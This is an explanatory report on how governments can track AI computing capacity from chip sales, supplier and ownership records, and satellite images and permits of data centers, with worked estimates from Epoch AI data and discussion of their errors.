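# Compute data as a basis for government situational awareness about AI

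## What compute data is and what governments hope to learn from it

Compute data are measurements of the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). They cover the specialized chips that companies buy, the data centers that house those chips, the capacity that AI developers rent, the computation used to train a model, and the hardware that a country holds. Researchers compile the figures from company accounts, satellite images, building permits, customs records and technical papers. Governments want them because private companies build most of the leading AI systems, disclose little about work in progress, and need a great deal of hardware to do that work.

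Governments hope compute data will give them "situational awareness", a term from aviation and the military for knowing what is around you and what is about to happen. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists it with policy agility and incident response as one of three key capacities for managing AI risk (CNAS, 2025). For AI, it means knowing who can build frontier models (those at or near the highest current capability), how much computing capacity each of those developers has, when the next large increase in capacity will arrive, and what that increase might make possible.

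Officials need compute data for different purposes. A regulator drafting rules has to know whom they should cover, while an intelligence service watching a rival state cares more about quantities and dates. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the most demanding case, arguing that governments must be able to tell when to restrain AI development, and must have that ability before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research. Otherwise, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The paper's minimum reporting requirements for developers include their hardware stockpiles.

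### From reading papers to counting hardware

The proposal that governments should monitor compute for this purpose predates ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic called for a permanent capacity inside government to measure AI, and to repeat the measurements so that officials would notice change. They were responding to cases such as facial recognition and deepfakes, which had reached the public before governments had any plan for them, although researchers had worked on the underlying techniques for well over a decade.

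Most of their paper deals with benchmarks, publication counts and tests of systems already on sale, but its few paragraphs on compute contain the core of the later idea. Inputs to AI research, such as computation, data and funding, may sometimes give earlier warning than performance scores. For language models, research on scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's performance and its size, data and compute) had already linked the compute used to build a system to its potential for benefit and harm. A government that monitors where developers are using large amounts of compute might therefore learn early who is about to build a highly capable system.

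A simple way to track compute is to read published papers and work out how much computation each result took. This method became much less useful in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and declined to share the figure. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* points out that laboratories had until then disclosed compute requirements alongside their large releases. When a paper omits the figure, observers have to look to the hardware for that information.

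*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for using compute data to track AI. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, GovAI, Cambridge and elsewhere, treat compute mainly as a policy lever, and visibility into who develops and uses advanced AI is one of the benefits they expect from it. Data and algorithms, two other ingredients of an AI system, are information that anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is public. Skill is another ingredient, but measures such as citation counts capture it poorly. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. Analysts can count them and look up their speeds on data sheets, and only one company can use a given chip at a time.

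In their comparison, the authors rate compute high for both detectability and quantifiability, data and algorithms low for detectability, and talent low for quantifiability. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. The authors also concede that their focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases the analysis toward concluding that compute matters.

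High prices also make compute easier to observe, because spending on this scale is hard to keep out of financial reports. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that publishes open datasets on AI, the release price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

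An analyst can track most of the world's supply of AI chips by following a handful of companies. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The exception is Huawei's Ascend chips, which may be the most important ones for a Western government to count. Huawei builds them through a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

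Sastry and colleagues suggest that a government can start with press reports and other open sources to identify who could build the most capable general-purpose systems. Companies seldom publish exact amounts of compute, but it is usually possible to tell roughly who has a lot of it. Satellite imagery can help extend these estimates to whole countries. They also suggest combining scaling laws with trends in compute growth, algorithms and talent to forecast which actors will matter and what AI might do in coming years, a task they compare to the climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They consider relying on open sources coarse-grained and insufficient on its own, so they also discuss legal reporting duties.

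*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring capabilities would be more direct than monitoring compute, but notes that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. The hardware has to be in place earlier. The need for some early sign is still unmet, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the gaps in its field.

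### The units

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Developers use them for training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the trained model produces answers or takes actions. Both consist of huge numbers of additions and multiplications.

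One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data center in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). "Compute" can refer to either, so it helps to check which one a source is reporting. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for numbers stored in 8 bits. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed; if this one reached 40% of it, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

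Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), with a simple formula:

H100e = number of chips × (rated 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ rated 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI bases this comparison on 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that the major laboratories now train with it and that it is common in inference. Nvidia's data sheets usually advertise the speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations, which is double the speed that applies to most work.

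The H100e unit compares chips by their specifications on paper and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, by an index that accounts for memory and communication. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. An official who tracked H100e alone would have missed much of the growth in the world's ability to run AI agents.

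Electrical power is the other common measure, because outsiders can often estimate a building's power before they know what chips are inside. Epoch AI separates four nested levels: the chips, the servers that contain them, all the computing equipment including network switches, and the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and losses. IT power is the peak draw of all the computing equipment. A headline about a "one-gigawatt" site could refer to either IT power or total facility power, which differ substantially. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's collection have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power.

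### From chip to model

Chips pass through several organizations before they are used to produce a finished AI model, and observers can measure something different at each stage. Epoch AI maintains a public dataset for nearly every stage.

TSMC makes the logic die (the part that does the arithmetic) and packages it with the memory. Analysts can estimate how much wafer, packaging and memory capacity each chip designer uses. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers it tracks spent roughly $53 billion on these components in 2025. Component data is the earliest evidence in the supply chain and the least specific, since nobody can tell from a wafer which laboratory will use it.

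The next data come from sales. Designers such as Nvidia report revenue, and customs offices record shipments. Together, these records show how many chips were sold and sometimes who bought them. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, roughly half of them Nvidia's. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. After delivery, a server may sit unused for some time until it has a building and a power supply.

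Satellite images of data centers show cleared land, roofs and cooling equipment, while permits list backup generators. Epoch AI uses these details to estimate a site's IT power, and uses IT power to estimate the number of chips. For some sites, it assumes that servers and networks add 74% to the power the chips draw. On that assumption, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 57,000 chips of 1,000 watts each. Because data centers take months or years to build, their construction offers the best evidence of when computing capacity will next increase.

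After that, the chips become harder to trace. Their owner is often a hyperscaler, a very large cloud or internet firm such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which rents them to the company that uses them. The rental contracts are often secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not establish who uses it, since customers can access many of these systems remotely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore estimates the compute a developer uses and the compute it owns in separate datasets.

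A tenant uses some of its chips to train new models, some to run experiments and some to serve customers. The key measure of a training run is its total FLOP, which depends on how many chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently. The cloud provider often bills by the chip-hour, so it already knows part of this. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that developers could tell the public, or at least their home government, the expected dates and FLOP of a frontier run before it begins. Without such disclosure, outsiders mostly estimate the total afterward.

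The chain ends with a released model, which anyone with access can test. By then an observer may be able to link an estimate of training compute to a named developer and a known set of abilities, but the estimate no longer gives much warning. Data from earlier in the chain gives more warning but is less specific. Wafer orders, for example, come early, but the chips could go to almost anyone. The size of a training run can be tied to one developer, though it usually becomes known late.

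### The two inferences

Compute data can answer the four questions only if two inferences hold. The first is from an observable trace, such as a sales figure or a row of cooling fans, to an amount of compute. The second is from that amount to what the resulting AI can do.

Analysts can estimate compute from the traces it leaves, and they can quantify the error. In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales, the high end is about twice the low end. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling roughly every nine months, so a range that wide equals about nine months of growth. This uncertainty can hide which of two similar companies is ahead, but it is unlikely to make a minor company look like a leader. Governments need only this inference to judge how much capacity exists and when more will arrive. They can also largely rely on it to judge who can build frontier AI,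 though secret rental contracts are probably a bigger source of error there than miscounted chips.

It is harder to predict what an increase in compute might make possible. That depends on how well compute predicts capability, on algorithmic progress (improvements in method that reduce the compute needed for a given result), and on what the developer chooses to do with its chips. Sastry and colleagues themselves describe training compute as only a high-level proxy for a model's capabilities.

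*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that talk of scaling laws turned compute budgets into an "unusually legible single-number summary" of how advanced a system is, although the underlying causes are complicated. Policymakers then moved from treating compute as a bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a proxy for the risk that someone will weaponize AI. The paper is about controls on weaponization, but its objection also applies to early warning. Compute data is worth collecting because compute is easy to count, but that doesn't show that the count tracks what a government is worried about. An intelligence service could know the capacity of a rival's data center to within a factor of 1.5 and still have little idea what the tenant will be able to build there.

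## Counting AI chips from sales, supplier and ownership records

Nvidia seldom publishes how many AI chips it sells, but every quarter it reports how much money they bring in. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset explains how to get from that revenue to a count. The analysts start with the "compute" part of Nvidia's data center revenue, which leaves out gaming chips and networking gear, and deduct a few percent for software and cloud services. They split the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and divide by price:

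units of a model = compute revenue × the model's share of revenue ÷ its average price

Multiplying the units by the chip's rated speed relative to an H100 then gives H100e.

### One quarter of Nvidia sales

Between July and September 2025, Nvidia mainly sold two versions of its Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100. Nvidia also sold some remaining Hoppers and a few H20s, a slower model designed to comply with US export rules for China. Epoch AI's January 2026 figures for the quarter are as follows.

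| Chip | Price | Implied revenue | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $43,000 | $23.3 billion | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | $12.8 billion | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $25,000 | $3.2 billion | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $12,000 | $0.2 billion | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| All | | $39.5 billion | 1,032,000 | | about 2.37 million |

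For the B300, dividing $23.3 billion by $43,000 gives 541,000 chips, and multiplying by 2.53 gives 1.37 million H100e. The full model uses a range of prices, $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300 when sold as part of a larger system, and repeats the calculation with random draws from each range. This gives a 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e for the B300.

The price is uncertain because Nvidia publishes no price list. Estimates for a rack of B200s range from $36,000 per chip (the bank HSBC) to $49,000 per chip for smaller buyers (the research firm SemiAnalysis). If the assumed price is 10% too high, the count will be about 10% too low.

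Nvidia has published one set of figures that can be used to test the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100 equivalents, the model's total was about 10.7 million, 7% to 8% below Huang's total of about 11.6 million.

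That is close, but the Hopper part of the test is not independent of Huang's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the analysts fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made Nvidia's prices too high. The corrected model then produced a higher Hopper count than Huang had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions. The 15% miss on Blackwell is probably a better guide to the method's error.

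### Chips without a sales record

The method needs more guesswork when a company designs chips for its own data centers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for fiscal 2024, and its managers have said that custom processors make up 65% to 70% of its AI chip revenue, which implies $8 to $8.5 billion for that year. Meta, the other main customer that year, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

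Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from what it costs to make. The analysts add up the costs of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then apply Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. Epoch AI's median price for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same money would buy 50% more chips.

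The mix of chip generations can matter more than the price. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how quickly Google moves production to new TPUs. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%.

Epoch AI's biggest known error involved Amazon's Trainium2. In January 2026 the institute estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of these chips, and noted in the dataset that it was relatively confident shipments had passed 2 million. In February Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, so a government relying on Epoch's point estimate would have had a count that was too high by a factor of 1.8. The analysts had good evidence for roughly a million chips at two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, but they had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. They later expressed their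 guesses as ranges, with the sites holding 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and Anthropic using 60% to 90% of the total. This produced an estimate of 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which includes Amazon's figure near the bottom.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and combines unit estimates from outside analysts, who disagree. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C for 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, or 530,000 H100e with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000.

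That range looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers come to about 390,000 H100e at Epoch AI's own conversion rates, which is below the bottom of the range. The dataset includes a warning not to take the Huawei unit ranges too literally, which an intelligence service should heed.

The difficulty comes from what Huawei discloses and does not apply to every Chinese chipmaker. Cambricon, a smaller designer listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI used the company's revenue breakdown to remove about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, leaving about 110,000 AI chips. At 0.26 H100e each, they total less than 30,000 H100e.

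### Before and after the sale

A chip recorded as sold may not be running yet. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, often a server maker, which still has to assemble the machine and ship it to a data center. The best evidence on the delay comes from CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out AI chips and regularly discloses its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip owners dataset puts CoreWeave's lag at one quarter in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year.

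The one-quarter figure fits the known dates, since Nvidia first booked substantial B200 revenue in the last quarter of 2024 and CoreWeave began offering the chips to customers in February 2025. The five-week figure rests more on inference. A company would lose a lot of money by leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips in storage, and CoreWeave's managers said they had installed more than 50,000 "within weeks" of getting access to the buildings. Epoch AI assumes a lag of several months for chips that went to OpenAI.

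At Nvidia's sales volume in the third quarter of 2025, a five-week delay would leave about 0.9 million H100e sold but not yet working. A delay of a full quarter would leave 2.4 million.

The parts of a chip can give earlier warning. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components dataset covers logic wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut processors), high-bandwidth memory, and CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins processor and memory. The analysts estimate the supply of each from the accounts of the companies that make them, or from industry reports:

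- TSMC reports its revenue by manufacturing process. It earned $8 billion from its 3-nanometer process in the last quarter of 2025, which at an assumed $20,000 per wafer comes to 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis counted about 385,000.
- The memory makers SK Hynix and Micron disclose enough to estimate their high-bandwidth memory revenue. Dividing a company's revenue by its market share gives the size of the whole market, about $35 billion in 2025.
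- TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so the figures come from industry reports. They show growth from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, with 90,000–110,000 expected by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging and memory come about eight weeks before the sale. If it then takes between five weeks and three months to get the chip running, component data can show new computing capacity roughly three to five months before it is in use. Analysts lose some of that lead time waiting for quarterly accounts. Plans for new packaging lines give earlier notice, but they are forecasts and the lines can be delayed.

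The components dataset's consumption figures for each designer are of little use as an early warning of chip sales, because Epoch AI derives them largely by shifting its own sales estimates back in time. Only the supply estimates and Nvidia's inventory offer separate evidence.

Inventory can be large. Nvidia's was $21.4 billion in January 2026, valued at production cost. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. These chips had already used wafers, packaging and memory, but a sales count would not include them.

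### The world stock and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold in recent years totaled more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). At full load, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. By May 2026, the estimate had risen to about 20 million H100e, with more than 10 million sold in 2025. Much of the increase probably came from adding sales from late 2025, since the January dataset included Nvidia's sales only up to late October.

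The computing power sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. That estimate's trend line began in 2022 and so included the surge of 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in a year. Planners looking two years ahead would expect quarterly sales to grow about 11-fold at the earlier rate but only about 6-fold at the newer one.

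Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between product generations, because Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

These growth rates are for new sales, and the total stock can grow at a different pace. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the world stock tripled in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, they will add about 25 million H100e that year and bring the total to about 45 million. The newest data for one chip family fit this projection. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, from about 800,000 chips. The January dataset had 0.8 million H100e for the same quarter of 2025, so TPU shipments also grew 2.5-fold.

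The total leaves out some chips because Epoch AI follows only six designers. It believes the rest account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta says it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most are probably much slower than an H100. The gap could widen as more AI companies design their own chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip.

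### Assigning chips to owners

Sales figures give the total number of chips, but a government also wants to know who has them. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half, but not how much each one buys. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated the split, mostly for 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI adjusted those estimates to fit Nvidia's totals and be broadly consistent with what each company spent on buildings and equipment. In the adjusted estimates, Microsoft stayed at 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta rose from 11% to about 13%, Amazon and Google were each at about 9%, and Oracle was at 7% or 8%.

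A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their spending alone would suggest.

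Some companies disclose enough for a direct estimate. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and later reported its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100e by the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the deployed part of that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. For xAI, the developer of the Grok models, Epoch AI counts the chips running in the company's two data centers near Memphis, which came to about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

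Epoch AI then assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. On this basis, it finds that the five hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share of Nvidia compute is lower, at about 60%, and most of the difference comes from the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

The combined share is more reliable than the split between companies because it is based largely on Nvidia's own disclosures. The estimates for Amazon and Google, for example, are too rough to show which of them owns more Nvidia hardware. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't list in full, many of them smaller cloud companies, so an unmonitored developer could rent from one of them without appearing in the data. The dataset does not show who rents any of the chips, and it covers smuggled chips in a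 separate estimate.

Attributing every TPU to Google will also become inaccurate in 2026. Broadcom's chief executive told analysts that the company is now shipping TPUs for Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in that quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Estimates of chip ownership therefore have to divide this revenue among more customers, and Broadcom does not disclose the split.

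### How much the yardstick matters

Adding up past sales treats every chip as if it were still in use. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. It expects the effect to be small, and its data support this. All the Nvidia chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.4 million H100e, so scrapping every one would reduce a stock of 20 million by only 7%. Chips waiting to be installed are probably a bigger source of error.

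The choice of H100e as the unit matters more, because it leaves out differences in memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100e. Nvidia's move from the B200 to the B300 in 2025 added about 100 gigabytes per chip, but both chips count as 2.53 H100e.

This matters little for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit and where Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate. When a finished model answers questions or carries out tasks, the limit is often how quickly the chip can move data in and out of memory. Large models also run across many chips, so the links between chips affect speed too.

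Epoch AI measured the 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity for running AI agents with its Inference Performance Index, which it introduced in November 2026. At that rate, capacity doubles about every five and a half months, while rated 8-bit speed doubles in just under nine. If both rates continued for two years, capacity for running agents would grow 21-fold and H100e less than 7-fold. H100e is still a reasonable unit for judging who could carry out a large training run, but a government that wants to know how many AI agents a company could run at once should use the index.

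## Measuring AI data centers from satellite images and permits

Sales records can show that Oracle bought many chips, but not where it installed them or when they started running. To find that out, analysts study the data centers themselves. A large AI data center takes a year or more to build, which gives satellites time to photograph the construction. It also turns nearly all the power it draws into heat, so it needs cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors where satellites can photograph it.

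### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually starts with a lead, such as a news story, company announcement or social media post, and then searches the area in free satellite images. Its analysts first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They searched Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and identified the buildings on it as Amazon's because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

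Many large buildings look alike from above, so the analysts look for three things together:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, either around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows along the walls and have no fans.
- A substation to connect the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray slab with transformers and cables, but in China a building often covers it.

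A warehouse can have the same footprint as a data center, but it will have trucks and loading bays around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's dataset wrote the study.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days at ten meters per pixel, which is enough to tell when land was cleared or a roof was completed. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters. Recent high-quality images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so an analyst on a small budget may have only a few for each site.

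Permits contain much of the information missing from satellite images. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. It may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Backup power used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less of it. Permit rules vary by state and county, and a site can span more than one. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2, its second data center near Memphis, across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

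Companies sometimes disclose these figures themselves. Crusoe, which is developing the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in an annual impact report. Elon Musk has posted details of xAI's sites on X.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's cooling model rests on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analysts then calculate:

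IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of its computing equipment. Unless it has better evidence for a site, Epoch AI sets this ratio at 1.2 if the data center belongs to a hyperscaler and at 1.4 if it belongs to any other company.

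One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard rule.

The next step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

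For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74, so servers and networks add about 74% to the chips' own power. The analysts then convert the chips to H100e as they do for sales figures. If a company has disclosed its chip count, they can reverse the calculation to get a more reliable figure for power.

Analysts cannot see which chips a building holds, so they usually infer the type from the owner and the opening date. For instance, they assume that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. This guess can affect the compute estimate as much as the power estimate does. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100 equivalents, and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 50% more computing power per megawatt, so New Carlisle is the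 largest site by power but not by compute.

### Stargate Abilene

Abilene is a good test of the method because Epoch AI has six sources on its power. Some give the capacity directly, while others are estimates based on the cooling model or the chip count. They put each building's total facility power between 139 and 190 megawatts. After comparing all six, Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

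At a peak PUE of 1.4, a 147-megawatt building has 105 megawatts of IT power. If it holds Blackwell chips rated at 1,200 watts, each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. The building can therefore power about 50,000 chips, or 127,000 H100e. Epoch AI recorded an increase of about that size at Abilene between September and December 2025, from 130,000 to 250,000 H100e.

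With the same assumptions, the lowest of the six power figures gives 120,000 H100e per building and the highest gives 164,000. An analyst with only the highest source would have estimated the building's computing capacity at 29% above Epoch AI's chosen figure. That is a modest error, but this is one of the best-documented sites in the world, and most sites have fewer sources.

### How accurate and complete the estimates are

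Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. So a site listed at 1,000 megawatts would usually have a true IT power between about 710 and 1,400 megawatts. For compute, the factor is 1.3 for the record-holding sites, which Epoch AI has studied most closely, and 1.5 for the rest.

These margins may be somewhat optimistic. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the analysts learned the true cooling capacity, and its other predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But many of the reference values are estimates, and the analysts had tuned the model on the same data after finding larger errors. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

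The worst published error was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. They knew that was unrealistic for the building's size, and later learned what the units were. A mistake that inflated an estimate by 50% could be much harder to catch, because the result would still look plausible.

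Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the dataset had 13 sites and about 15% of the total when it launched in November 2025. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44%. Adding about a dozen sites by December raised the share by only two points, partly because the world's total capacity was also growing.

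Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI listed only one Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, in the data behind its June 2026 analysis of the largest data centers. It has since added others, including Huawei's at Horinger.

### Announcements compared with images

The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check two companies' public claims. One of them, Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. An image from the day before the announcement shows a marked-out perimeter and disturbed earth, so the claim was accurate.

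Six months later, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before that press release shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If it didn't, it announced their completion at least four months early.

The images also show that the site missed its original opening date. Khazna first said it would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but builders were still working on the roof in mid-November. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, which would put the opening in April 2026 at the earliest. Khazna had already moved completion of the first phase to December 2026 in the April 2025 press release. An official who relied on the original announcement would have expected the capacity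 more than a year too soon.

The second case, xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, was already running. The local utility had published an image that labeled one substation at 8 megawatts and a planned one at 150. A third substation was about the same size as the planned one, so the study estimated that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's announcements confirmed this, though the second substation supplied 142. Epoch AI's cooling-based estimate of the site's capacity was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

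According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Turbines are a favorable case for imagery because they are large and stand outdoors, and their number can be compared with a legal limit.

### What the skeptics have right

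In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to determine the number or type of chips, or the site's power consumption, from an image.

They are right that overhead images cannot distinguish a B200 from an older chip. Epoch AI gets that information from sales and ownership records. The study acknowledges this limit and claims only that images can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

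Heim and Pilz look too pessimistic about estimating power. The Omaha and Abilene examples show that analysts can estimate a large site's power capacity fairly closely when its cooling is visible and they have documents to check against. Actual consumption is harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts average use at 60% to 80% of capacity, but a photograph of fans doesn't show how heavily the chips are used on a given day or whether every rack is full.

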